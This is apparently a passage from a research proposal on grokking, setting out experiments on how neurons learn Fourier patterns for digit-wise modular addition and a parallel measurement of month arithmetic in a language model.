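The p = 23 network of He and colleagues is a natural starting point, but a prime modulus has no half-regular versions. A table of similar size that does have them uses 25 symbols, each standing for two digits from 0 to 4. The digits add separately modulo 5, so (3, 4) + (4, 2) = (2, 1). The table has 625 pairs and 12 Fourier modes, which are waves over both digits. As with a prime modulus, no mode has a built-in advantage. Sivasankar's transformers grokked on this table in all 20 runs.

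The baseline network would have one hidden layer of 512 ReLU neurons, with separate weights for the two inputs. It would train with AdamW, using the step size and weight decay from He and colleagues unless pilot runs showed that the new table needed different values. Each skill would have 400 correctly labelled pairs, and another 125 pairs would be held out of training.

| Property | Smaller and larger change | Matching control |
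|---|---|---|
| Small input space | Add an irrelevant third symbol with 2 or 4 possible values, but show each pair with only one. Coverage falls from 64% to 32% or 16%. | Show each pair with all 4 values, which keeps coverage at 64%. |
| One-hot tokens | Make one of the 12 waves 1.5 or 2 times as strong in the input code. | Assign the same codes to the symbols at random. |
| Exact symmetry | Replace the addition table for one or both digits with an irregular 5 × 5 Latin square. | Use the full addition table with shuffled names. |
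| Single skill | Train on two or three additions, each with its own shuffled names. | Use three operation symbols that all mean ordinary addition. |
| Uniform sampling | Make a symbol's probability inversely proportional to the fourth root or square root of its rank. | Shuffle the pair weights for the larger change. |
| Noise-free labels | Add 44 or 100 wrongly labelled pairs, so that 10% or 20% of labels are wrong. | Train on 351 correctly labelled pairs and no others. |

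These changes hold the width and the number of correct pairs per skill constant, except in the last control, which uses fewer pairs to match the noise in the gradient. The skewed runs keep all 400 pairs, although the effective number falls to about 360 or 245.

Each of the three findings needs its own measure:

- **Competition.** Within neurons, record the share of squared magnitude at the strongest mode. Across the network, count how many modes it needs to recover 95% of its accuracy.
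- **Alignment.** Record the cosine of the phase misalignment as well as its sine, to catch phases that are off by half a turn. For patterns without phases, test whether the two input patterns predict the output pattern.
- **Clean-up.** Save the weights throughout training. After the network has fitted its training pairs, track how much weight remains outside the useful modes, how well that weight still reproduces the training answers, and how many neurons are idle.

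The timing of generalisation is a poor substitute for these measures. Memorisation came before generalisation in all 179 of Sivasankar's runs that grokked, so a signal that appears before generalisation may only reflect memorisation. The time at which neurons organised also correlated only weakly (0.18) with the time of generalisation.

The delay also varies a lot by chance. When Gu and colleagues trained networks on shuffled addition tables, the random seed for training accounted for about 93% of the variation in when they generalised. The design therefore uses ten seeds, with the same ten sets of starting weights in every setting where the network's shape allows it. By chance alone, a measure would move in the same direction for at least nine of the ten seeds about 2% of the time.

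Two changes together may have an effect that neither has alone. Suppose the share at the strongest mode is 0.95 in the baseline, 0.85 with noise and 0.80 with skewed sampling. If the effects simply add up, the share with both should be 0.70. A result of 0.45 would point to an interaction of −0.25. Six properties form 15 pairs, and testing each pair with both larger changes gives the following count:

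| Part of the design | Settings | Runs with ten seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 10 |
| Two changes for each property | 12 | 120 |
| One control for each property | 6 | 60 |
| Pairs of larger changes | 15 | 150 |
| Baseline and larger changes with a second learning rule | 7 | 70 |
| Total | 41 | 410 |

Testing every combination of the six properties at three levels each would take 7,290 runs. The smaller design can't detect interactions that require three changes at once. It also involves many comparisons, so a few will look significant by chance. Any surprising interaction would need a second test with new seeds.

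### Results that would separate the three views

The irregular Latin squares are the clearest test, as long as the network learns them well enough to generalise. If its neurons then form no dominant patterns in any basis, while the wave patterns learned for ordinary addition survive noise and skewed sampling, the details of the learned mechanism probably come from the task.

If training mechanisms are general, neurons should still specialise on the irregular tables, but in patterns other than waves. The patterns they settle on should start out stronger or better aligned than their rivals. Researchers could test this by strengthening a losing pattern in the starting weights and training again. If that pattern now wins, patterns compete in the same way without the symmetry of addition.

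In the table with one regular digit, two of the 12 waves depend only on that digit. If symmetry in the data determines the patterns, those two waves should stand out for every seed. Changing the seed should matter much less than it does in the baseline, where no wave has an advantage.

These outcomes can occur together. Symmetry could determine which patterns are available while the growth law selects among them. The half-regular table could show both effects in one network.

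### A matching measurement in a language model

To look for the same processes in a language model, researchers would need its training text and checkpoints from the start of training, preferably from several random initializations.

Months are convenient to test because twelve months have only six frequencies. Researchers could calculate from the text how strong each frequency should be, then track all six in every neuron of the chosen layers. Tracking only the neurons that end up periodic would guarantee finding dominant frequencies. An untrained model and randomly reordered months would serve as baselines. The search should also include the periods used for ordinary numbers, because Llama-3.1-8B uses these to add months.

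To test for alignment, the experiment would have to compare the phases at which each neuron reads the month and the interval with the phase it writes for the answer.

To test for clean-up, researchers need a list of the calendar questions and sums that appear in the training text. At each checkpoint, they could remove the periodic components and test whether the model still answers the questions it has seen. If that ability later fades while the intact model keeps answering unseen questions, this would be evidence that training removes memorised answers. Researchers would also have to check that the model had not simply stopped encountering those questions in the training text.

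These comparisons also need to control for the optimizer. *Grokking Can Be Steered* reports that 24% of the neurons in a 30-million-parameter language model were nearly unused when training added weight decay to the gradient before Adam rescaled it. With AdamW, which applies weight decay separately, 0.9% were nearly unused. Two language models could therefore differ greatly in their number of nearly unused neurons even if they had trained on the same text.
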